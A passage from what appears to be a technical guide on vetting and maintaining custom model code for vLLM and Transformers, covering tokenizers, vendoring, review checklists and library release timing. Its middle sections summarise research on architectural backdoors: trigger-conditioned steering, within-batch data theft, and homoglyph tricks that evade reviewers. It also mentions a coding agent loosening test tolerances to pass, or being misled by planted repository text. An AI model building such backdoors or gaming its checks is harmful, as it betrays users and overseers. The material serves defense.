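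Writing the vLLM class is often the largest part of the job. It usually can't be a copy of the Transformers class, because vLLM has its own layers for splitting a model across GPUs and storing earlier tokens. If the architecture is one that vLLM already supports under another name, the plugin can point to the existing class, as Embedl's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* (2026) does for variants of Llama and Qwen3. But `config.json` isn't enough to establish that two architectures are the same. Modular gives the example of Qwen3, whose configuration looks like Llama 3's. Qwen3's code also normalizes the query and key vectors before attention, and this step doesn't appear in the configuration. The output comparison therefore has to cover the vLLM version too.

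Plugins also let code run without the trust flag. vLLM calls every general plugin it finds among the installed packages, so a careless `pip install` could add one that nobody approved. vLLM's *Plugin System* describes an environment variable, `VLLM_PLUGINS`, that limits loading to named plugins. Organizations should set it on production servers.

### Tokenizers that still need the flag

A model with native support can still fail to load with the trust flag off, because its tokenizer is separate code. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* lists versions of vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, that support the model's architecture, but its commands for both engines turn the flag on. The tokenizer is the most likely reason, since the model's repository has used its own `tokenization_kimi.py`. Transformers now also includes the architecture, but Hugging Face notes that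 the official repositories still lack a correct "fast" tokenizer and points users to a converted one in a contributor's account.

A fast tokenizer stores its rules in a data file, `tokenizer.json`, so it needs no Python from the repository. Converting a custom tokenizer to this format is usually neater than copying its code in house, but small mistakes are easy to miss. After Moonshot AI tried this for K2.6, a user reported in a discussion of *Kimi-K2.6* that the number 1234, which used to be split into "123" and "4", was now split into "12" and "34". This caused no crash, but the model would have received numbers in a form it hadn't seen much in training. Moonshot withdrew the change, and another user traced the fault to a pattern that the file had marked as plain text instead of a regular expression.

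Token IDs are whole numbers, so a converted tokenizer's output must match the original's exactly. Baseten's *Kimi-K2.6 fast tokenizer (no custom code)*, a conversion for benchmarking tools that can't enable remote code, matched the original token for token on samples of program code, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, special tokens and long texts. The most thorough test is in prince-canuma's *Kimi K3 tokenizer*, which converted a later Kimi tokenizer from a recorded commit and compared the two versions on 10,000 random multilingual strings and all 256 control tokens. The test covered control tokens both when they should work as controls and when they should be treated as plain text. The plain-text case matters for security because a user might type a control token into a chat.

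Neither conversion is official. A company can convert the tokenizer itself and reuse the test method, rather than add another third-party repository to its approved list. If conversion doesn't work, the plugin can call the registration methods that Transformers also provides for tokenizers and processors.

### Breakage after library upgrades

Vendoring freezes the model's own files but not the libraries they import. On October 29, 2026, Hugging Face released Transformers 5.21.1 to fix remote-code loading in vLLM, which an earlier release had broken. According to the release notes copied by Releasebot, the problem came from configuration classes that set `rope_scaling`, a position-encoding option, during initialization. A vendored configuration class that sets the same option should fail in the same way, because it inherits from the same Hugging Face base class.

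Vendoring avoids faults in the remote-code loader, like the one in version 5.12 that affected some local copies. These faults are easier to wait out than other kinds because Hugging Face will fix them for everyone.

The move from Transformers 4 to 5 broke many custom models. vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), a public list of the problems, gives 17 architectures a maximum Transformers version, mostly because of custom code. Eleven of them stop at 4.57. The other six worked with early releases of version 5 and then broke, three after 5.1 and three after 5.3, so staying within one major version is no guarantee. The same list includes tests that vLLM had to turn off, for reasons such as these:

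| Problem with Transformers 5 | Affected model |
|---|---|
| The custom class lacks a new list of weights shared between layers | Jina Embeddings v3 |
| The code uses a position-encoding function that Hugging Face removed | PaddleOCR-VL |
| The code reads values from tensors that don't contain data yet | InternVL2 |
| The model's numerical results changed | GTE |

The last row is the most worrying, because a model that gives slightly wrong numbers doesn't produce an error message. After every upgrade, teams should compare the model's outputs with the saved reference outputs again, not just check that the model loads.

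According to a bug report on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6*, Moonshot supports only Transformers versions from 4.57.1 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. A company whose security policy requires version 5.17.0 or later can't use any of these, so it has to update the custom code itself or switch to native support with a converted tokenizer.

Publishers sometimes repair their code, but vendored copies don't get those repairs automatically. By April 2026, Moonshot AI had a change titled "Transformers v5 support" in the tokenizer code of Kimi-VL, an image-reading model. A company that had copied the file earlier would have had to find that change or write its own. The proposal *Fix: accept add_special_tokens in encode()* addresses a speed problem in Kimi K2.5's tokenizer, which ran slower code and logged a warning whenever a program used a standard Hugging Face option. This significantly slowed the processing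 of prompts of around 20,000 tokens. A team with a vendored copy might put up with the slowdown for months without knowing that somebody had already written a fix.

### Owners, licenses and patches

Each vendored model needs a named owner who tests it before library upgrades and watches the publisher's repository. One IBM project requires a model's definition to name any vLLM plugin the model needs, and the Python package that owns the model must install that plugin. This way, the model doesn't depend on a plugin that one engineer added to one server. A code-owner rule on the `company_models` folder can also stop people from adding unreviewed copies.

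The owner needs to keep the license from the commit the company copied, because publishers change licenses. In February 2025, GSAI-ML switched *LLaDA-8B-Instruct* from Apache 2.0 to MIT in a commit that changed only three lines of the README. Both licenses require the company to keep the license text and copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also requires a notice in each file the company modifies.

Copying only the Python files can leave some license and copyright notices behind. Moonshot AI's K2.6 repository, for example, has a license file and a separate file of third-party notices. Modeling code also tends to borrow from other projects, so one repository can have several copyright holders. The Linux distribution Debian lists Meta, NVIDIA and Arcee AI alongside Hugging Face as copyright holders for Transformers.

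Local changes are easiest to manage the way pip does it, with an untouched copy of the original and each change in its own patch file. *Kimi-K2.5 使用指南*, a user guide from Huawei's AI chip project Ascend, at least gives the address and commit of the repository its code came from, though it shortens the commit hash to seven characters.

A scheduled job can compare the publisher's newest commit with the recorded one and notify the owner. It should include the README and license, or it would miss a change like LLaDA's. The owner can then review the publisher's changes with Git:

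```
git diff OLD_COMMIT NEW_COMMIT -- '*.py' '*.json' README.md 'LICENSE*'
```

Comparing the untouched copy with the publisher's new version shows the publisher's changes without the company's own patches mixed in. If the changes are worth having, the owner replaces the untouched copy with the new version, reapplies the patches and repeats the output comparison. A patch that no longer applies often means that the publisher has changed the same lines, perhaps to fix the same bug.

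### VeOmni's generated code

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has automated much of this in VeOmni, its open-source framework for training models. VeOmni modifies code that comes with Transformers, not code from model repositories, so the trust flag isn't involved. But its developers also have to keep a modified copy up to date.

They used to change Transformers in memory while the program ran, a technique called monkey patching. The result depended on the order of imports, and nobody could read the final code in one place. VeOmni's *Modeling Code Generation (patchgen)* describes the replacement:

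1. An engineer writes a short file that names a Transformers module and the classes, functions or methods to replace, and can give a reason for each.
2. A tool called patchgen reads the module's source from disk without importing it, makes the replacements and writes one complete Python file. The file's header records the Transformers version and the patches.
3. The tool saves a list of differences from the original, and both files go into VeOmni's code base. Engineers may not edit them by hand.
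4. When someone proposes a relevant change, an automated check generates the files again and rejects the change if they differ from the saved ones.

The generated file for Qwen3 has about 600 lines, and a reviewer can focus on the marked differences. VeOmni's *Support New Models* also requires tests against the original model, including the training loss and the backward pass on at least one type of accelerator.

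The same approach should work for remote code. patchgen finds a module by searching Python's normal import path, so a team could point it at the untouched copy of LLaDA's file. VeOmni generates its files from the installed version of Transformers, so upgrading the library reveals what Hugging Face has changed. The team would lose this benefit, because its copy of LLaDA's file would change only when somebody replaced it. Until then, the check would keep passing even if the publisher had updated the original.

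VeOmni also supports only one Transformers version at a time, despite its automation. That version was 5.2.0 in an early edition of VeOmni's *Transformers v5 Notes* and 5.9.0 in a later one. It is now 5.16.1, just below the security minimum of 5.17.0.

A vLLM plugin has similar limits. vLLM (2025) recommends plugins over maintaining a modified copy of the whole engine, and promises to keep the registration function available. But the plugin's developer has to keep the model class compatible with each new vLLM version. Embedl, which sells model optimization software, used to edit vLLM's source code directly and found that every update broke something. Its plugin is much easier to install, but still replaces six internal parts of vLLM, any of which could change.

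### Porting with coding agents

Coding agents can now do some of this work. VeOmni publishes instructions for an agent that adds a new model in six phases. The agent first reads the model's configuration, modeling code and any processor settings. Reading the modeling code should help it avoid the Qwen3 mistake that Modular describes. The agent then looks for the most similar model that VeOmni already supports and works out which patches are needed. The last two phases connect the model to the training program and test it. Hugging Face's guide for Transformers developers also has a section on contributions by agents.

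These instructions are evidence that developers use agents for porting, but they don't show how much time the agents save or how often their ports are correct. Porting and repairs after a Transformers upgrade are good tasks for an agent because it can run a test that compares outputs, see where the numbers diverge and try again. A script is enough to make an exact copy of two files, and matching hashes prove that nothing changed.

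The saving also has a limit, because somebody still has to review the code. If a port takes five days and its review takes three, an agent that cut the porting to one day would halve the total from eight days to four, and three of those four would be review. The review might take longer than before, because reviewers would have to read the agent's new code as well as the original.

The agent needs isolation too. A model repository can contain text meant to mislead an agent, and a misled agent with company credentials could do a lot of damage before anyone reviewed its work. The reference outputs and the tolerance should be stored where the agent can't edit them, since loosening the tolerance is the easiest way to make a failing comparison pass.

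## What a review of modeling code can and cannot catch

Pinning and vendoring depend on somebody reading the Python before anyone runs it. Hostile code can attack the computer, for example by stealing access tokens, or it can make the model misbehave, for example by giving false answers whenever a certain word appears. Attacks on the computer usually need operations that modeling code rarely needs, so a search has a fair chance of finding them. Code that makes the model misbehave may use only the additions and multiplications that every model contains, so a search may miss it.

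### Code that could attack the machine

The reviewer starts with one commit and a list of every Python file the model can load, and reads those files in a text editor without importing them. The checks below are ordered roughly from code that executes earliest to code that brings in other code.

| Check | Look for | Usually harmless | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs at import | Statements outside functions, class bodies, decorators, default arguments | Constants, a logger, a test for an optional package | Any other call that does real work |
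| Processes and network | `subprocess`, `os.system`, `socket`, `requests`, `urllib` | An image processor that opens an address the user supplied | A shell command or a fixed address |
| Code made from text | `eval`, `exec`, `__import__`, `importlib` | A test for whether a package is installed | Text from a settings file, the weights or the web |
| File writes | `open` in write mode, `shutil`, changes to `os.environ` | A tokenizer that saves its vocabulary where the user asks | A path that the code chooses itself |
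| Unsafe deserialization | `pickle`, `torch.load`, `allow_pickle=True` | A conversion script that loading never reaches | Any use during loading |
| Nested loads | `from_pretrained`, `hf_hub_download`, `torch.hub.load` | An example in a comment | Another repository, or a hardcoded trust flag |

The first row covers more code than people expect. Python evaluates a default argument when it runs the function's definition, so `def build(x=setup()):` calls `setup` during the import, even if nothing calls `build`.

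Plain text searches also return many harmless lines. For example, a search for `eval` matches `model.eval()`, which switches a PyTorch model from training to inference and is unrelated to Python's `eval`. A short script using the `ast` module can tell the two apart. Some models compile their own GPU code when they load, which starts a compiler on the user's machine. This can be legitimate, but reviewing and compiling the code beforehand is safer.

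A nested load extends the review to the second repository.

Searching by name fails if the code assembles the name while it runs or decodes it from a long string. Ordinary modeling code has almost no reason to do either, so the reviewer can reject the file and ask the publisher for a readable version, which takes much less time than working out what the passage does.

### Reading an ordinary forward pass

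The rest of the review concerns the `forward` functions, which turn the model's input into its output. Here is a simplified version of one from vLLM's file for DeepSeek-V2, with new variable names and comments:

```python
def forward(self, positions, x):
    # One trained layer produces queries, keys and values together.
    combined = self.qkv_proj(x)
    # Fixed sizes decide where to cut the result.
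    query, key, value = combined.split(self.sizes, dim=-1)
    # Rotary embedding adds word order to queries and keys.
    query, key = self.rotary_emb(positions, query, key)
    # Each token gathers information from the tokens it may see.
    gathered = self.attn(query, key, value)
    # A second trained layer mixes the results.
    return self.o_proj(gathered)
```

Each line uses the result of an earlier one, and the same steps apply to every token. No line compares the input with a constant, singles out one user's request, or adds an unexplained stored vector. The reviewer still has to open `rotary_emb` and `attn`, because a line that looks harmless can call a function that does something else.

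Legitimate models break these patterns too. A model that reads images typically looks for a specific placeholder token ID and replaces it with the image data. Mixture-of-experts models send tokens through different layers depending on each token's content. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the architecture is supposed to do, and a security specialist who has never built a model may not be able to tell an unusual feature from a malicious one.

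### What automated scanners found

Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners over custom code from the five hubs in their study. They began with 128,487 Python files. A call graph, which maps the functions that each function can call, reduced these to 67,009 files that could run when a model loads. The results for Hugging Face's repositories with custom code were:

| Scanner | Repositories flagged | Most common alert | Share of that scanner's alerts |
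|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | An `assert` statement | 78% |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | NumPy inside PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Possible timing attack on a secret | 98% |
| YARA | 6.98% | The JT 3D file format | 83% |

Most of these alerts don't indicate a real risk. For example, model authors use `assert` statements, which stop the program if a condition is false, to check that a vector can be split evenly among the attention heads. Bandit warns about `assert` because Python skips these checks in optimized mode, which matters if the check protects a login page but hardly matters for a check on a vector's size.

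A timing attack measures how long a program takes to compare a guess with a secret. Modeling code seldom holds secrets, but it's full of variables with "token" in their names, and security scanners often treat that word as a sign of a password or access key. This probably explains many of CodeQL's 34,132 timing alerts, and may also explain why possible hard-coded passwords made up about 11% of Bandit's findings.

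YARA searches for byte patterns that appear in known malware or file types. JT is a format for engineering drawings, so a match in a Python file is almost certainly a coincidence. The next two rules look for signs that a program checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, as some malware does. Each rule had exactly 1,260 matches, which suggests that the same text triggered both.

The study cites earlier work that put Bandit's precision at about 91%. Bandit can be that precise and still produce this much noise, because an alert about an `assert` is correct whenever the file contains one.

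Some of the remaining alerts deserve attention. Bandit reported 3,803 downloads from the hub without a fixed commit, and Semgrep reported 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch and 494 uses of `eval`. The checklist has rows for these, and a reviewer can read the few that turn up in one repository. Turning off the `assert` rule with `bandit -r model_code --skip B101` would have removed more than three-quarters of Bandit's alerts on Hugging Face.

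Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, the kind of tools Hugging Face uses to check uploads. None reported anything in the code that could run at load time. These tools mostly inspect saved model files for dangerous pickle data, so a clean result, or the "ok" badge beside a file, is little evidence that the Python code is safe.

The scans do not establish whether a repository is safe. Nobody confirmed that the flagged repositories were malicious, and a scanner can miss hostile code that matches none of its rules. The counts may also include the same line many times, because many repositories hold variants of one model with copies of the same files.

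### Backdoors made of ordinary operations

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Attackers can plant one in the weights by tampering with the training data. An architectural backdoor is in the modeling code instead and can consist entirely of normal tensor operations. It doesn't open a file, contact a server or call `eval`, so it can pass every check in the table above.

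In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea with image classifiers. They added a path that carried the original image directly to a late layer, along with a few fixed operations that responded to a small checkerboard pattern. On a standard test with ten classes, the altered model was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a clean one. With the checkerboard in the corner of each image, the altered model's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

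They then discarded the weights and retrained the models from scratch on photographs of faces. Two backdoors planted in weights disappeared, but the architectural one survived. When the pattern was present, the model identified everyone as Will Smith. An organization that trains its own weights because it distrusts the publisher's can still get a backdoor from the code.

This first design recognized only certain simple patterns, and the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits. It presents 12 types of backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker picks the result. All 12 worked every time in the paper's tests without reducing accuracy on normal images. The median type needed nine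 extra lines of code and slowed the model by about 5%.

More recent work applies the method to models that handle both text and images. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, change the model's internal vector $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + T(x)\,s,$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed vector that pushes the model toward the attacker's goal. If $T(x)=0$, then $h'=h$ and the model calculates exactly what it would have calculated anyway. Benchmarks and output comparisons will miss the backdoor unless the trigger happens to be among the test inputs. In one experiment, the backdoor made Alibaba's Qwen3-VL refuse every question that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on other questions stayed the same.

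These are laboratory results. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a commercial scanner that has flagged suspected architectural backdoors in public files on Hugging Face, but as of that survey, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger one. The attack is plausible and takes few resources, but there's no good estimate of how common it is.

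Researchers have proposed several checks, none of which covers every design:

- Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture in which the input can reach the output without passing through trained layers. In a language model, the reviewer can list every place that uses the raw token IDs. Normally these go to the embedding table and perhaps to a mask or an image placeholder.
- Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the compiled computation graph for unexplained branches, and banning chains of fixed mathematical functions with a list of exceptions. They also show a harmless object detector whose graph looks a lot like a backdoor.
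- The same study put small trainable layers before and after the model to distort triggers. This disrupted the backdoors at little cost in accuracy, but somebody has to train the layers, which is a lot to ask for a large language model.

Tracing the raw input through the code works best against an attacker who doesn't know the final weights and so can't predict the values in the inner layers. A publisher who supplies both code and weights can predict those values, and can write code that uses them to recognize a trigger deep inside the model, where tracing token IDs won't reveal the check.

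Briglia and colleagues also tried to catch a backdoor while the model runs. Their detector measures how similar the internal vectors of neighbouring layers are and raises an alert when the pattern differs from the one seen with clean inputs. It caught all 500 triggered questions to Qwen3-VL and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, an older image-search model, it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.9%. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, even the 2.6% rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms daily. An attacker could also make the change harder to detect by spreading it over several layers.

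Running natively supported code removes this kind of backdoor because the altered `forward` function never runs. It may also reveal that the model had been altered. Briglia and colleagues store $s$ with the model's weights, so a native class would have no place for it, and Transformers normally lists weights that it didn't use. Somebody should find out why each unused weight is there.

### Leaks between users in the same batch

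Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few added operations can break this separation by copying data from one request to another.

An attacker who sends the trigger can receive another user's answer or replace it. Both attacks work every time the trigger fires, since they only move data within the model's memory. A third version steers the other user's answer, for example by making it repeat their question, which the attacker can then steal. With the best choice of layer, this worked in 88% to 100% of trials on three small language models. The attacker can easily collect data from whichever users are in the same batch, but would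 have difficulty spying on one particular person because they can't choose whose requests those are.

For companies that serve many customers, this is the most serious of the published designs. Isolation doesn't stop it because the stolen text leaves in the server's response to the attacker, over a connection the server has to allow, and the code needs no password or access to another machine.

Küchler and colleagues also built a defense, which analyzes the computation graph before deployment. It gives each user in the batch a number and follows these numbers through every operation. For each value in the calculation, the checker stores only the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the labels combine as

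$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\bigl(\min(a,c),\,\max(b,d)\bigr).$$

Adding two values from user 3 gives $(3,3)\star(3,3)=(3,3)$. Mixing in a value from user 5 gives $(3,5)$, and no later step can make the two numbers equal again. The model passes if everything in user 3's output has the label $(3,3)$, and every other user's output has only that user's matching label. The weights have a neutral label, so they don't change the labels of the values they are combined with.

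The team ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face's ONNX community, which uses a format that stores a model as a fixed graph of operations. It proved 361 files free of such leaks, found leaks in 269, and could do neither for the other 1,050. The leaks it found were accidental and came from a compression step that rounds numbers according to the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly change the rounding for everyone else. That would be hard to exploit, but ordinary code review could easily miss it.

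The test took no more than 30 minutes on any file, which makes it the most attractive automated test in the literature for the models it can handle. But it needs an ONNX graph with fixed sizes, so it can't check a new architecture that runs as Python in vLLM. A proof covers only the input sizes tested. It also covers only leaks between users, so a model could pass and still give false answers to anyone who types a trigger.

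If the checker doesn't work for a model, the operator can put only one customer's requests in each batch. This wastes some GPU capacity, but it prevents leaks between customers within a batch, whatever the code does. The operator can also test for accidental leaks by sending the same question alongside different requests and comparing the answers, but this would miss a backdoor that activates only on a trigger.

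### How often human reviewers notice

Two of the backdoor studies tested whether people could find the altered code. Langford and colleagues recruited 11 students and researchers, told them that models might contain a backdoor, and gave them two minutes with each one. The participants identified the backdoor in 37% of the cases where there was one. (The paper's text also gives a figure of 10 out of 55, but those 55 cases include 25 clean models.) They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 clean models, so their suspicions weren't very informative.

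Detection rates varied widely with the design of the backdoor. Four out of five reviewers found one backdoor, but only one in eight found another. A third backdoor used look-alike letters from other alphabets, so that several different variables all appeared on screen as `x`. One reviewer in six found it, although the editor displayed a warning about the characters. A script that rejects variable names with non-ASCII letters would catch this trick every time.

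Briglia and colleagues gave 14 practitioners a clean version and a backdoored version of each of two model files. The altered code made up about 1% to 1.5% of each file. In the first 15 minutes, before any warning, nobody raised a security concern, and most people preferred the backdoored version of both models. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors.

Both samples are small, and the time limits were tight. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can cover 13 lines in two minutes and 100 in 15 minutes. The experiments are good evidence that quick reviews fail, but they can't show how often a careful, day-long review would succeed.

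In a larger study of ordinary vulnerabilities, *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change with two planted weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. Participants asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a related experiment in which many developers missed a well-known flaw, but a significant portion of them found it once they knew the change contained one.

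Adding a checklist to the security instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the planted flaws. This weakens the case for checklists, including the one at the start of this section. That checklist is probably most useful as a record of what someone searched for, and much of it can be automated. Explicitly asking reviewers to look for malicious code is likely to help more.

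*SeRe* (2026), which introduces a dataset of security reviews, summarizes evidence from real projects. In one study, only 1% of review comments on Google's Chromium browser project concerned security. Another, of 3,126 open-source projects, linked thorough review to fewer vulnerabilities but found that the number of reviewers mattered little. This is only a correlation, since careful teams may differ in other ways, but it suggests that adding a third or fourth reviewer won't make up for hurried reading.

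### Reviewer hours per model

None of these studies measured how fast a careful reviewer reads modeling code, so the hours in the table assume 400 lines an hour for a brisk review and 200 for a slow one. DeepSeek's file for the language model inside DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text in images, has exactly 1,993 lines, or about 41 bytes per line. The other line counts are estimates that apply this ratio to the file sizes of *Kimi K2.7 Code*.

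| Code | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, language model file | 1,993 | 5 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, language model file | about 1,900 | 5 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, image and connecting code | about 1,300 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, four Python files together | about 4,000 | 10 | 20 |

A first review of Kimi K2.7 Code would therefore take one person between one and a half and three working days, or twice as much labor if two people read everything. This estimate excludes time spent understanding the architecture, questioning the publisher or testing the model. Comments and license text take less time per line than average, while a dense attention function can take far more.

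Much of this code isn't new. In the header of Kimi K2.5's main file, Moonshot AI credits two earlier models, DeepSeek-V3 and the image-and-text model LLaVA. A company that has already reviewed those models' code can compare the files and read mostly what changed. If 10% of the 3,200 lines in Kimi K2.7's two modeling files differed from code the company had approved, reading those 320 lines would take 50 to 100 minutes, instead of 8 to 16 hours for both files in full.

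Comparing two versions of a file may also improve detection. Participants in the experiment by Briglia and colleagues had both versions of each file, so a line-by-line comparison should have shown them the 1% to 1.5% of lines that were altered, or 20 to 30 lines in a 2,000-line file.

Hugging Face often renames and reorganizes an architecture's code when it adopts it, so a text comparison with the native code can show hundreds of harmless differences. Comparing one component at a time (attention, position encoding, normalization, expert selection, the cache and the output layer) works better. For each difference, the reviewer looks for an explanation in the publisher's technical report. An extra normalization step is probably fine if the report describes it, but the publisher should explain any extra branch that the report doesn't mention before anyone approves it.

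Hugging Face says Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code now have native support, so a company can run those models without the repository's architecture code and use the native version as a baseline for reviewing their successors' code. The company still needs to review code for newer models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose loading example sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

### Language models as reviewers

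A language model can read 4,000 lines of code in minutes. In published tests from 2025 and 2026, language models were useful for suggesting places to look but unreliable at deciding whether code is safe.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) tested both on the same projects. The language models scored higher on F1, which combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. But they raised more false alarms and couldn't reliably give a flaw's exact location. The paper recommends static analysis tools for audits that need precision and language models for use during development.

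*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested leading models on individual functions and also found that false alarms were the main problem. The models' false positive rates ranged from 15% to 46%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of all samples as vulnerable, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 about 65%, and two smaller models 69%. For a modeling file with 60 harmless functions, the lowest false positive rate would produce nine false reports, a manageable number to check by hand, but the highest would produce about 28.

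Open models that a company can run on its own machines did poorly in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), and a substantial share of their reports were about harmless code. The best performer, Qwen2.5, was already old, so the result is weak evidence about the best open models available now. Newer models have also replaced the leading ones tested that May and may well do better.

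Missed flaws are harder to measure and matter more for this purpose. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested whether a model stops after finding the most obvious problem in a file, using files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens with one, three, five or nine planted vulnerabilities. A reviewer can reduce the risk of the model stopping early by asking it about one component or one checklist row at a time, rather than whether the whole file is safe.

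Almost none of this research concerns architectural backdoors. The exception is a small test from January 2024, in which Langford and colleagues gave two free chatbots the six altered models from their user study. GPT-3.5 found no backdoors. Google's Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it also flagged harmless parts and sometimes refused to answer. Both systems are obsolete, so the test is weak evidence about current models.

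A company can get better evidence by testing its own setup. Someone familiar with the architecture adds a few harmless but unexplained changes to a file the company has already approved, such as a branch that multiplies a vector by one when a particular token appears. The reviewing model then checks altered and untouched copies without being told which are which. Twenty copies of each would give a rough estimate of how often it misses changes and raises false alarms. The test is worth repeating whenever the company changes the reviewing model or its prompt.

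Comments in the code can mislead a language model as well as a person. An easy precaution is to run the review again on a copy without comments and look into any large disagreement between the two runs.

### A short approval standard

A workable standard can combine cheap automated checks with a limited amount of careful reading:

1. The team fixes the commit of every repository involved and lists all the Python files that loading or inference can reach.
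2. Scripts search for everything in the checklist and for non-ASCII variable names. A reviewer explains each remaining result in writing, and unreadable or encoded code means rejection.
3. An engineer who knows model architectures compares the code with the closest natively supported architecture, and with any ancestor the company has already approved. Every difference in the forward computation needs a documented purpose.
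4. A second reviewer, with explicit instructions to look for malicious behavior, reads the changed parts and traces where token IDs and other raw inputs go.
5. A language model reviews the same code one component at a time. People check its findings, and its silence doesn't count as approval.
6. The approved model runs in isolation. If it serves several customers, their requests go in separate batches unless a tool has proved that the deployed graph keeps them apart.

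The two people have different jobs because the evidence gives little reason to expect much benefit from having both do the same one. Steps 3 and 4 might take an afternoon for a model similar to an existing one, but could take most of a week for an entirely new design. If nobody available understands the architecture well enough to do step 3, the company shouldn't approve the code.

Approval under this standard means the reviewers found no attack on the machine and could explain the calculation. It can't rule out a well-hidden trigger. If one manipulated answer could do serious harm, as when a company uses the model to approve payments or screen job applicants, the company should limit what the model can decide alone, even after a clean review.

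## Waiting for native library support

An organization that waits until Transformers or an inference engine supports an architecture doesn't have to review or maintain its own modeling code. The wait can last from zero days to most of a year, and it is hard to predict unless the model's publisher arranged support in advance.

### How an architecture gets into the library

Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* describes four routes for a new model:

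- **Release day.** The publisher emails Hugging Face a few weeks ahead, and the two work in a private copy of the library until the launch. Hugging Face sometimes writes the code itself.
- **Same week.** Models in high demand usually arrive within a week, even if the publisher never got in touch.
- **Later.** Other models wait until Hugging Face has time or an outside volunteer picks up the request.
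- **Hub first.** The publisher uploads its own Python, and users need the trust flag. Hugging Face often adopts the popular ones later.

The contributor first works out how the architecture differs from those already in the library, then writes a "modular" file that borrows from existing models and contains mostly the differences. A tool expands this into an ordinary, self-contained modeling file. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the modular format greatly reduces the number of lines of code people have to write and review.

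The contributor also writes tests. Hugging Face gives priority to integration tests, which run the tokenizer, processor and model together on a real checkpoint. An automated check enforces rules about how the files are organized, and a maintainer reads the code before accepting it.

These steps check that the model works and that Hugging Face can maintain it. They don't include a security audit, and Hugging Face doesn't promise one. The contribution guide mentions attackers only in its advice on bug reports, which says that theoretical bugs are generally not worth fixing unless an attacker could exploit them. The project's release notes, which Releasebot copies, include a fix for a code-scanning alert and several changes by a security bot, but these protect the build system rather than examine new architectures.

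An integration test compares outputs, so it would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. A publisher could include one, since it can write its own contribution to the library. The modular format helps a little because an unexplained branch is easier to spot in a short file of differences than in 2,000 lines of mostly familiar code.

Reviewers' time is the main bottleneck. Hugging Face says proposals written by coding agents have overwhelmed its maintainers, and it asks first-time contributors not to use agents for now. If a company has an agent port a model and submits the result without further work, Hugging Face will probably reject it. Hugging Face accepts AI-assisted work if the contributor discloses it, coordinates with the maintainers first and checks every changed line.

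vLLM can get an architecture in two ways. It can run the Transformers version directly, so some models become available in vLLM as soon as Transformers has them. For models where speed matters most, vLLM's developers write their own version. They did this for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains. Moonshot shared the design before the release, and NVIDIA and AMD contributed code for their chips. The team then tested the running model on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where it scored 0.976. This is good evidence that the port is accurate. The announcement doesn't mention a security review.

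### Faster releases in Transformers 5

Most organizations install released versions, so an accepted contribution doesn't help them until the next release. Transformers 4 had a new minor version about every five weeks. According to the release notes for version 5, copied in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, minor versions would come out every week so that users could get new models sooner.

The actual pace has been slower. Between version 5.0.0 in late January 2026 and version 5.22.0 on October 29, Hugging Face published 22 minor versions, or one every 12 to 13 days. The gaps are also uneven. From 5.14.0 to 5.22.0, the shortest was three days and the longest 26. If contributions are equally likely to be accepted on any day, and the gaps between releases are $g_1, g_2, \dots$, the average wait for the next release is

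$$\bar w = \frac{\sum g_i^2}{2\sum g_i}.$$

For those eight gaps, this gives an average wait of about 8.5 days. A strict five-week schedule would give 17.5 days and a weekly one 3.5, so the change has saved about nine days so far. A company that upgrades only once a month loses this gain, because its own schedule adds about 15 days on average. It could upgrade early when a release includes a model it is waiting for.

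Hugging Face can add the most prominent models in a patch release, without waiting for the next minor version. It added GLM-5.3-Flash, a large Chinese model, in 5.16.1 on the same day as 5.16.0, and Reflection AI's Beam in 5.20.1 a day after 5.20.0. The faster schedule therefore matters most for models in less demand.

### How long the wait has been

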